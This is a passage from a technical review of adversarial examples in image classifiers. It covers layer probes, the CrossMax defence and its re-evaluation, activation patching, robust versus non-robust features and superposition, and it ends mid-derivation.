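Guessing would give 10%, so the middle blocks clearly retain information about the original class. But the method lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to between 80% and 83%. The researchers also chose the blocks by their accuracy on attacked images, and the attack targeted only the network's output. An attacker who knew about the vote could target the blocks as well.

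Researchers can also try to reconstruct an image from a layer's activations. *FDA* (2019) used this method to compare a clean image with its PGD version, and the two reconstructions were very similar. The paper also introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack, which targets internal features instead of the output scores. This attack removed much of the clean image's content from the later layers. A perturbation can therefore erase the evidence for the original class, but an attack on the output can succeed without doing so.

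A result in *LAFEAT* makes the separation between layers look less general. The paper describes a PGD attack on the 17th convolutional layer of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which scrambled the features across the entire network and made the final output wrong. The study examined the most active channels instead of using linear probes, and it attacked a different network, so it doesn't directly contradict the ResNet152 result, but it shows that damage to a middle layer can spread to the output.

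*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that the activations of clean and attacked images differ substantially at all levels. Adversarially retraining only the early layers made networks much harder to attack, but retraining only the late layers did not. The paper concludes that the vulnerability begins with unusual activations in the early layers.

This conclusion is compatible with accurate probes in the middle of a network. An early disturbance may not change a probe's prediction because it is too small or points in the wrong direction, but later layers may still amplify it into an error. In that case, the problem starts before the layer at which the original class loses, and a repair may work best well before that layer.

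### Readable does not mean in use

Suppose a layer has two units, and both equal +1 for a dog. The later layers use only the first unit and predict "dog" when it is positive. An attack changes the first unit to −1 and leaves the second at +1, so the network predicts "cat". A probe that computes its "dog" score as half the first unit plus the second still gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is positive. The probe can still read the original class from this layer because it uses the second unit, which the later layers don't.

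The later layers might instead use the evidence for the dog but give more weight to the evidence for the cat. A probe can't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters for the idea of separate pathways because the surviving evidence for the dog has no effect on the decision in the first case, but still contributes to it in the second, even though it is outweighed.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied how the information a probe can read from a network differs from the information the network uses. It tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, or token. The researchers finetuned a transformer to count objects, then copied the token of the extra object from an image with two objects into an image with one. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. The same information can therefore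 affect the output in one layer but not in another.

One partial remedy is to read the intermediate layers with the network's own final classifier instead of a new probe. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the classification layer of an ImageNet-trained transformer, at every depth, to the token that summarises the image. After finetuning on blurred images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than in the original network. This readout can't use information that the final classifier ignores, but it can fail in early layers simply because the classifier was trained on the last layer's activations. Despite its title, the paper tests only blur and random-noise corruptions, so its results don't show where an attack overturns the original class.

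### A defence that combines the layers

If an attack on the output leaves the middle layers mostly correct, an engineer might combine the predictions of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this idea. Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Linear readouts then predict the class from several layers, and a procedure called CrossMax combines their scores:

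1. Subtract each readout's highest score from all of its scores, so that no readout can dominate with large numbers.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the readouts.
3. For each class, keep the $k$-th highest score, for example the third highest, and predict the class for which this is largest.

Suppose three readouts give "dog" and "cat" the scores (4, 2), (3, 2) and (0, 10), and an attack has fooled only the third. Averaging gives 2.3 for dog and 4.7 for cat, so the fooled readout alone makes cat win. Step 1 turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−10, 0), and step 2 leaves them unchanged. With $k = 2$, dog gets 0 and cat gets −1, so dog wins.

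Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The layer readouts accounted for only part of the CIFAR-10 result. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, the multi-resolution network reached 41%, adding the layer readouts raised this to 53%, and combining three such models raised it to 72%.

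Independent researchers soon disputed the figures. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reported that a stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. But the attack ran in rounds, and each round limited the perturbation relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that after 20 rounds the perturbation could reach 160/255, twenty times the intended limit. The researchers acknowledged the mistake.

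The corrected evaluation still found the defence much weaker than claimed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, combined the work of two teams and kept every perturbation within 8/255. They trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
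|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, but aimed at a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of both teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest early drop came from removing CrossMax while creating the attack. CrossMax had caused gradient masking, meaning the gradient no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples that existed nearby. Attacks made against the version without CrossMax also worked on the version with it.

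The best current estimates are therefore about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, for models trained with the released code. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines 54 layers, but calls this result preliminary. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and gave them a few classes to choose from. Most people chose the attack's target, such as "road" for a picture of a house, so some perturbations within the budget may change what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable in this way.

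These figures describe the whole defence, including the random changes, so they don't measure how much of the original class survives in the layers alone. In the earlier probe experiments, which test this more directly, every probe that Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked fell to 0% accuracy at 8/255. When they combined the layers of a standard ResNet152 with CrossMax, some accuracy survived up to 5/255, compared with about 3/255 for the last layer alone. The middle layers apparently keep the original class under a standard attack mainly because that attack doesn't target them.

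### Copying clean activations into an attacked run

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu applied activation patching to GoogLeNet to find out which activations affect the decision. The paper is a Stanford student report, so it deserves less weight than a replicated study, but it tests attacked images directly.

Rathi and Yu took 256 ImageNet photographs and used PGD to push each towards a randomly chosen wrong class. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 74% to 0%. They then patched one channel at a time, copying its clean value into the attacked run. With $D$ for the score of the original class minus the score of the target class, the effect of a patch is

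$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change $D$, and 1 means that it restored $D$ to its value for the clean image. For example, if $D$ is 10 for the clean image, −10 for the attacked image and −6 after patching, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2. The network still predicts the target class because $D$ is negative.

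For each image, one channel typically had a far larger effect than the rest. In one example, the best channel scored 0.208, against an average of 0.002. But the best channel varied widely between attacks:

| Attacks compared | Different best channels | Average effect above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 256 images with random target classes | 184 | 0.200 |
| One image with 256 target classes | 54 | 0.317 |
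| 256 images with one target class | 87 | 0.179 |

The best channel evidently depends on both the original image and the target class. The second row would show only one channel if the original image alone determined it, as would the third row if the target class alone did. Rathi and Yu also found no single channel responsible for adversarial errors in general. These results fit attacks that exploit many class-specific channels better than they fit a common adversarial pathway.

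Patching several connected channels together had a somewhat larger average effect, 0.261. Most of these circuits had two or three channels, and the largest had eleven. In one case, GoogLeNet had labelled a wooden spoon an ox, and patching a circuit returned it to "wooden spoon" with 99.8% confidence. The averages suggest that such recoveries are not typical. If the clean and attacked scores differ by equal amounts in opposite directions, a patch needs an effect above 0.5 to restore the original class.

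Of the 256 best channels, 254 were in layer 32 or later, and 161 were in the last 15 layers. Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly at first. This matches the probe results, but testing one channel at a time is biased towards late layers. An attack's influence may be spread over many early channels, each with little effect alone, while a late channel can directly support one class. Patching an entire early layer wouldn't resolve this either, because everything after a fully patched layer matches the clean run, so the original class would return at any depth.

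In a final experiment, Rathi and Yu altered the attacked images until the best channel's activation was close to its value on the clean images. GoogLeNet then classified 22% of them correctly. They report no comparison with a randomly chosen channel, so some of the recovery may have come from disturbing a fragile perturbation. They also didn't patch between clean images of the original and target classes, which would have shown whether the same channels separate those classes without an attack.

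Rathi and Yu used only 256 images because patching requires a separate run for every channel. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, which approximates the effects of all channels with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. This would make larger studies practical, but researchers would still need to check the most important channels by ordinary patching because the approximation assumes that the output responds linearly.

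More recent interventions on attacked vision models mostly concern visible attacks. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) defends robot-control models against conspicuous adversarial patches in the camera image by suppressing internal features, and measures task success with and without an attack. It also describes Dyslexify, a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Dyslexify counters typographic attacks, in which misleading words in a picture change its classification, by switching off the attention heads that pass information about written text to CLIP's summary of the image. This is causal evidence that typographic attacks depend on those heads. But the heads carry information about written text whether or not it is an attack, so they form a pathway for words, and the result is little evidence about perturbations too small to see.

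## How can a small perturbation override a robust feature?

If a network still uses the evidence for the original class after an attack, something else must outweigh that evidence. Many weak features can do this together. Each one barely predicts the class, and a tiny perturbation can reverse it, but combined they can outweigh one reliable feature that the attack leaves almost unchanged. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a mathematical model in which this happens. Later experiments suggest that real image classifiers also rely on such features, although some attacks work without them.

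### One strong feature against 10,000 weak ones

In the model, each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and is otherwise its opposite. The other $d$ features are only weakly related to the label:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

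Each weak feature is drawn independently from $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$, a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Tsipras and colleagues use $p = 0.95$ as their example and show that the weak features together are more than 99% accurate if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 when $d$ = 10,000.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.03)$, or only 51.2%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03$y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign therefore matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, about 99.9%, compared with 95% for the robust feature.

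The log-odds show how much weight each feature deserves. They are the natural logarithm of the probability that the label is +1 divided by the probability that it is −1. The contributions of independent features add up, and a weak feature with the value $x_i$ contributes

$$\ln \frac{e^{-(x_i-\eta)^2/2}}{e^{-(x_i+\eta)^2/2}} = 2\eta x_i$$

Suppose the true label is +1. Each weak feature then has a mean of $\eta$ and contributes $2\eta^2$, or 0.0018, on average. All 10,000 together contribute about 18, with a standard deviation of 6. The robust feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, when it matches the label.

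Now suppose that an attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. Shifting every weak feature down by that amount moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which changes the weak features' combined contribution from 18 to −18. The same shift only lowers the robust feature from 1 to 0.94, so it still supports the correct label. But the weak features now outweigh it, bringing the total to about −15, and the classifier confidently predicts the wrong label.

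The same figures give the accuracy of three possible classifiers:

| Features used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| All features, weighted by log-odds | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Adding the robust feature to the weak ones barely improves clean accuracy, so ordinary training has little reason to give it more weight.

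The attack becomes easier as the number of weak features grows. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, their combined contribution is 18 for any $d$, but reversing it only requires shifting each feature by $6/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.6 for 100 features, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.006 for a million. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that many small changes add up in a weighted sum. In this model, the same thing happens with features that do predict the label.

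The same can happen with a single feature. In a related model by Ilyas and colleagues, each class is a normal distribution, and a direction is easy to attack if the class means are close together but the data within each class vary even less along it. For example, a feature with a mean of 0.03$y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01 would also contribute 18 to the log-odds, and a shift of 0.06 would reverse it. A faint texture that hardly varies within a class might be such a feature.

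Tsipras and colleagues also proved that no classifier can escape the trade-off in their model. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against an attack with a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. This is because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. If the robust feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1, the input could be a clean one with a misleading robust feature or an attacked one with a correct robust feature. The robust feature is misleading on 5% of clean inputs and correct on 95% of attacked ones. A classifier that follows the robust feature when the two conflict therefore gains up to 19 points of accuracy under attack for every point of clean accuracy it loses.

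The best classifier for clean inputs in this model is a single weighted sum, like the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, so the attack needs no separate pathway. But the model doesn't show whether a deep network would compute the robust and weak features in different units or along overlapping directions in the same units.

To see whether real data behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the training images, the classifier trained in the ordinary way had 98.4% accuracy on clean images and 13.7% under attack, while the adversarially trained classifier had 94.1% and 76.1%. The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier are hard to trust, because they put its accuracy under attack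 (74.7%) above its clean accuracy (70.1%).

The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, if there were few enough of them, produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. This supports the idea that the weak features cause the vulnerability, at least for a linear classifier and two digits.

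### Training on robust features alone

It is easy to rank pixels by their correlation with the label, but the features of a deep network are harder to separate. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that it relies mainly on robust features. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in three steps:

1. Feed a training image, such as a dog, to the adversarially trained network and record the activations of its second-to-last layer.
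2. Take another training image at random and change its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
3. Label the changed image "dog".

Any feature that the adversarially trained network ignores should stay as it was in the randomly chosen image, where it had no relation to the label "dog". The researchers then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the original test images. Their budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change per pixel:

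| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the control (last row), rebuilding the images with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the gain in the third row must come from the features that the adversarially trained network preserved. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust classifier if the data mostly lack non-robust features.

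Still, training on the rebuilt images gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77.3% of rebuilt training images, 62.5% of rebuilt test images and 48.3% of original test images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that some robustness did not generalise to new images and that some was lost because the rebuilt images differ from the originals.

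More recent work suggests that the filter also lets some non-robust features through. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, a harder test. Robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The paper found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features and attributes the gap to them.

### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

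Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify clean images. They used PGD to perturb each training image, within a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class. They then changed the perturbed image's label to that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule and always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean images with the correct labels:

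| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class, because the new networks would have learned nothing about clean images from perturbations that only exploited quirks of the first network.

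Under the fixed rule, robust and non-robust features lead to different predictions on clean images. A network that learns the visible shape of the cats labeled "deer" will call a clean cat a deer, while one that learns the deer patterns in the perturbations will classify a clean deer correctly. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean test images and the label given by the rule for only 16.2%.

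The result reversed when the researchers created the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the label assigned by the rule for 65.5%. Small perturbations hardly changed the adversarially trained network's predictions, so they added few useful patterns, and the visible shapes predicted the labels best.

The fixed-rule result is the closest counterpart to the model of Tsipras and colleagues. On a clean test image, the robust features that the network learned favour one class and the non-robust features favour another, and the network's prediction follows the non-robust features more often. The result may somewhat overstate their influence, because the attack pushed each training image towards the target class and so may have made the non-robust features clearer than they are in natural photographs.

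### Attacks that only exploit bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments, together with replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that some attacks don't use features of the data at all. He created perturbations that fool one network $f$ while leaving an ensemble of ten similar networks $f_i$ correct, by minimising

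$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct one. If a perturbation contained real features of the target class, the other networks would respond to them as well, and the second term would rise. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
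| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the perturbed images gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the rule's label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned from the visible shapes and got nothing from the perturbations that helped it classify clean images. His results for ordinary PGD also show that neither robust nor non-robust features always prevail. The robust features prevailed more often in this setting, but the non-robust ones still had a clear effect.

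Nakkiran also built a task that intuitively has no non-robust features. The network had to distinguish black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted even the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction for almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so overfitting had created the vulnerability.

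In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) restated their claim that useful non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They said they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, in which an attack made for one network also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues had compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern because they neither transferred nor helped networks learn.

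The two sides therefore agree that both types of attack exist. How common each one is remains an open question, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* addressed in 2026. The researchers trained four more networks with the same design and data as the attacked network but different random starting weights. If a perturbation hardly changed the four networks' average prediction, they counted the attack as a bug. If it changed that prediction as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would, they concluded that the attack had manipulated features of the data. In ordinary networks, a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets used non-robust features.

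Bugs were also more fragile. The researchers took attacked images and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but images from an attack like Nakkiran's returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. In these cases the robust evidence was evidently still there, and a slight change to the image was enough to make the network follow it again.

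The idea that many weak features can outweigh robust ones thus explains ordinary PGD attacks better than it explains bugs. If any attacks rely on components that clean images barely use, bugs are perhaps the better candidates, because other networks detect no evidence for the target class in them. Neither Nakkiran nor the 2026 study traced these attacks through the network's units.

### Leaked features and copied mistakes

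Another objection is that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment may contain traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. But the attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that small correlation. The network can't learn this way under the fixed rule, because a real cat labelled "dog" has a value of at least 0.9, which still indicates "cat".

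In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets, well above chance, and 6.8% with the fixed rule, which is below chance and shows no sign of leakage. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure, and the total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Robust features could therefore account for more than a third of the random-target accuracy, and possibly a much larger share, since a linear classifier can't extract everything. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had introduced the fixed rule partly to exclude leakage. The 43.7% accuracy with the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random targets.

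The fixed rule also helps address a problem with the loose definition of non-robust features, which includes mixtures of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the fragile part, so a network trained under the fixed rule would link the robust part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. The networks trained by Ilyas and colleagues did not fail on clean images.

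Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the experiment needs adversarial perturbations. He trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it still classified clean test images better than expected. He therefore sees the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such errors also carry information about features. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass a "frog", and a new network trained on this mistake can learn the same association and recognise some real frogs. This explanation is plausible, but it means that learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the features are non-robust. The evidence for that has to come from the small size of the perturbations and the fixed rule.

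Researchers also dispute how useful non-robust features are outside the original task. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes research in which these features worked for supervised classification but did poorly in self-supervised learning (training without labels) and in transfer to other tasks. The 43.7% figure is for supervised classification, so this doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that non-robust features may be useful for fewer tasks than features such as shapes.

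### Non-robust features in medical images

The experiments of 2019 used everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, asked how much accuracy depends on non-robust features in five medical datasets, which include tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound images. They trained three versions of the same convolutional network for each dataset:

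- **All features:** ordinary training on the original images.
- **Non-robust features only:** training on perturbed images with random target labels, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with a budget of 4/255.
- **Mainly robust features:** adversarial training with the same budget.

They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a common diagnosis can't dominate the result. Non-robust features alone gave 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, they gave 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

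The researchers also tested the networks out of distribution, meaning on images that differ systematically from the training data. They used versions of the test images with blur, noise, changes in contrast and other corruptions. The contrast was large on PathMNIST and on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans:

| Dataset | Test images | All features | Mainly robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
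| PathMNIST | Corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | Original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST | Corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points for most datasets, with the chest X-rays as the exception. When networks used only non-robust features, their accuracy on corrupted images usually fell to just above chance.

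The accuracy a network can reach using only a set of features doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose without them. On PathMNIST, non-robust features alone give 59.2% accuracy, but a network that mostly avoids them loses only about 12 points, so much of what they predict must overlap with what robust features predict. The same is true in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where removing all 10,000 weak features lowers clean accuracy by only about 5 points, even though those features alone are 99.87% accurate.

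Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the networks trained on all features fell to almost 0%, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%. The robust features in these images were therefore sufficient for most diagnoses under attack, but the networks trained on all features didn't give them enough weight to outweigh the perturbation.

Some of these figures may overstate the role of non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, not the fixed-rule version, so leaked robust features could account for part of the 59.2% and 81.6%. Adversarial training also changes more than which features a network uses, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect a harder training problem. The corruptions were artificial, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The ordinary networks had no specific training against corruption, and such training might have narrowed the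 gap. The researchers expect similar trends in vision transformers and at higher resolutions but tested neither.

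## Are robust and non-robust features carried by the same neurons?

Robust and non-robust features probably share neurons in ordinary networks, but the only direct evidence comes from toy models. In these models, many features can fit into a few neurons, and changing one feature then disturbs the others. Experiments on photographs show that non-robust features often respond to small details of the objects that robust features respond to. If image classifiers store features the way toy models do, switching off single neurons won't separate their clean behaviour from their adversarial behaviour.

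### Small details of larger patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked what the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier respond to. These features could respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to the object, such as a faint camera pattern that happens to be common in photos of dogs. They could also respond to small parts of a recognisable pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is part of the dog but fine enough for a small perturbation to erase or imitate. Springer and colleagues use the term "entangled with robust features" for features of this second kind.

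To test for entanglement, they trained classifiers on non-robust features and tested them on images in which only robust features should be useful. Using the methods of Ilyas and colleagues, they trained on perturbed images with the wrong labels and tested on images rebuilt with an adversarially trained network. If non-robust features were unrelated artifacts, the rebuilt images should lack them, and the classifiers would perform at chance. If non-robust features respond to details of robust patterns, some of those details should remain in the rebuilt images.

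The budgets in the table are those of the adversarially trained networks that the researchers used to rebuild the test images. A larger budget means a more robust network.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, fixed rule | ImageNet, nine classes, random labels | ImageNet, nine classes, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
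| Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The fixed-rule columns matter most because they exclude leaked robust features. In those columns, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about twice chance. On CIFAR-10, it was only 1 to 4 points above chance, a margin that might differ in another training run.

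The non-robust features that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found in rebuilt images could also be artifacts rather than evidence of entanglement. If so, more robust rebuilding networks should let fewer artifacts through, and accuracy should fall as the budget grows. On ImageNet, accuracy didn't fall, so entanglement is the more likely explanation there.

However, the experiment compares separate networks. It shows that robust and non-robust features respond to related patterns in the images, but not that a single network computes both with the same neurons.

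Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary networks differ in which fragile details they use. An ordinary ResNet50 correctly classified 79.9% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with a slightly robust network (budget 1/16), but only 58.3% of those rebuilt with another ordinary network. Many small details may predict "dog" equally well, and each network may learn its own selection. This would explain why targeted attacks made against a slightly robust network fooled other networks far more often than those made against an ordinary one.

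### How features share neurons

A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction (a particular combination of neuron activities) instead of its own neuron. Researchers call this superposition. With more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap.

For example, two neurons can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

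$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron takes part in all three features and the second in two of them, so switching off either neuron damages more than one feature.

If the features have the values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's activity is $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. Later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting this activity onto its direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

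$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own value, and the sum is interference from the other features. In the example, $v_j^\top v_i$ is −1/2 for every pair, so a push of 0.4 along $v_1$ raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.4 and lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 by 0.2 each. A push of 0.4 in the opposite direction raises those two readouts by 0.2 each, although features 2 and 3 haven't changed in the input.

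Interference does little harm when few features are active at once. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Even when all three features are active, the feature with the largest value has the highest readout in this arrangement, because each readout equals $1.5a_j - 0.5(a_1+a_2+a_3)$ and the second term is the same for all three.

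Other arrangements are easier to exploit. Suppose two neurons store four features along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the network predicts the class whose feature has the highest readout. A clean input has the values 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, so class 1 wins. An attacker then raises feature 3 to 0.2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the attacked input | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
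| Readout | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The network now predicts class 2. The evidence for class 1 is unchanged and still the strongest in the input, but feature 3 cancels part of it inside the layer. If the layer had four neurons and the features did not overlap, the same change would not affect the prediction.

In a larger layer, an attacker can spread the interference over many features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the small contributions add up. If 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, changing each of them by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the target's readout by 400 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.4. The interfering features may be unrelated to either class, unlike the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which predict the label.

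### Predicting attacks from the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation on a synthetic task. Each input contains a group of numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ hidden units and computes a score for each of $k$ classes, where $k$ is larger than $m$. Because the researchers could recompute the correct class after an attack, they could exclude perturbations that had changed it.

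For this network, they derived the perturbation of a given length that does most to make class $t$ overtake class $s$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

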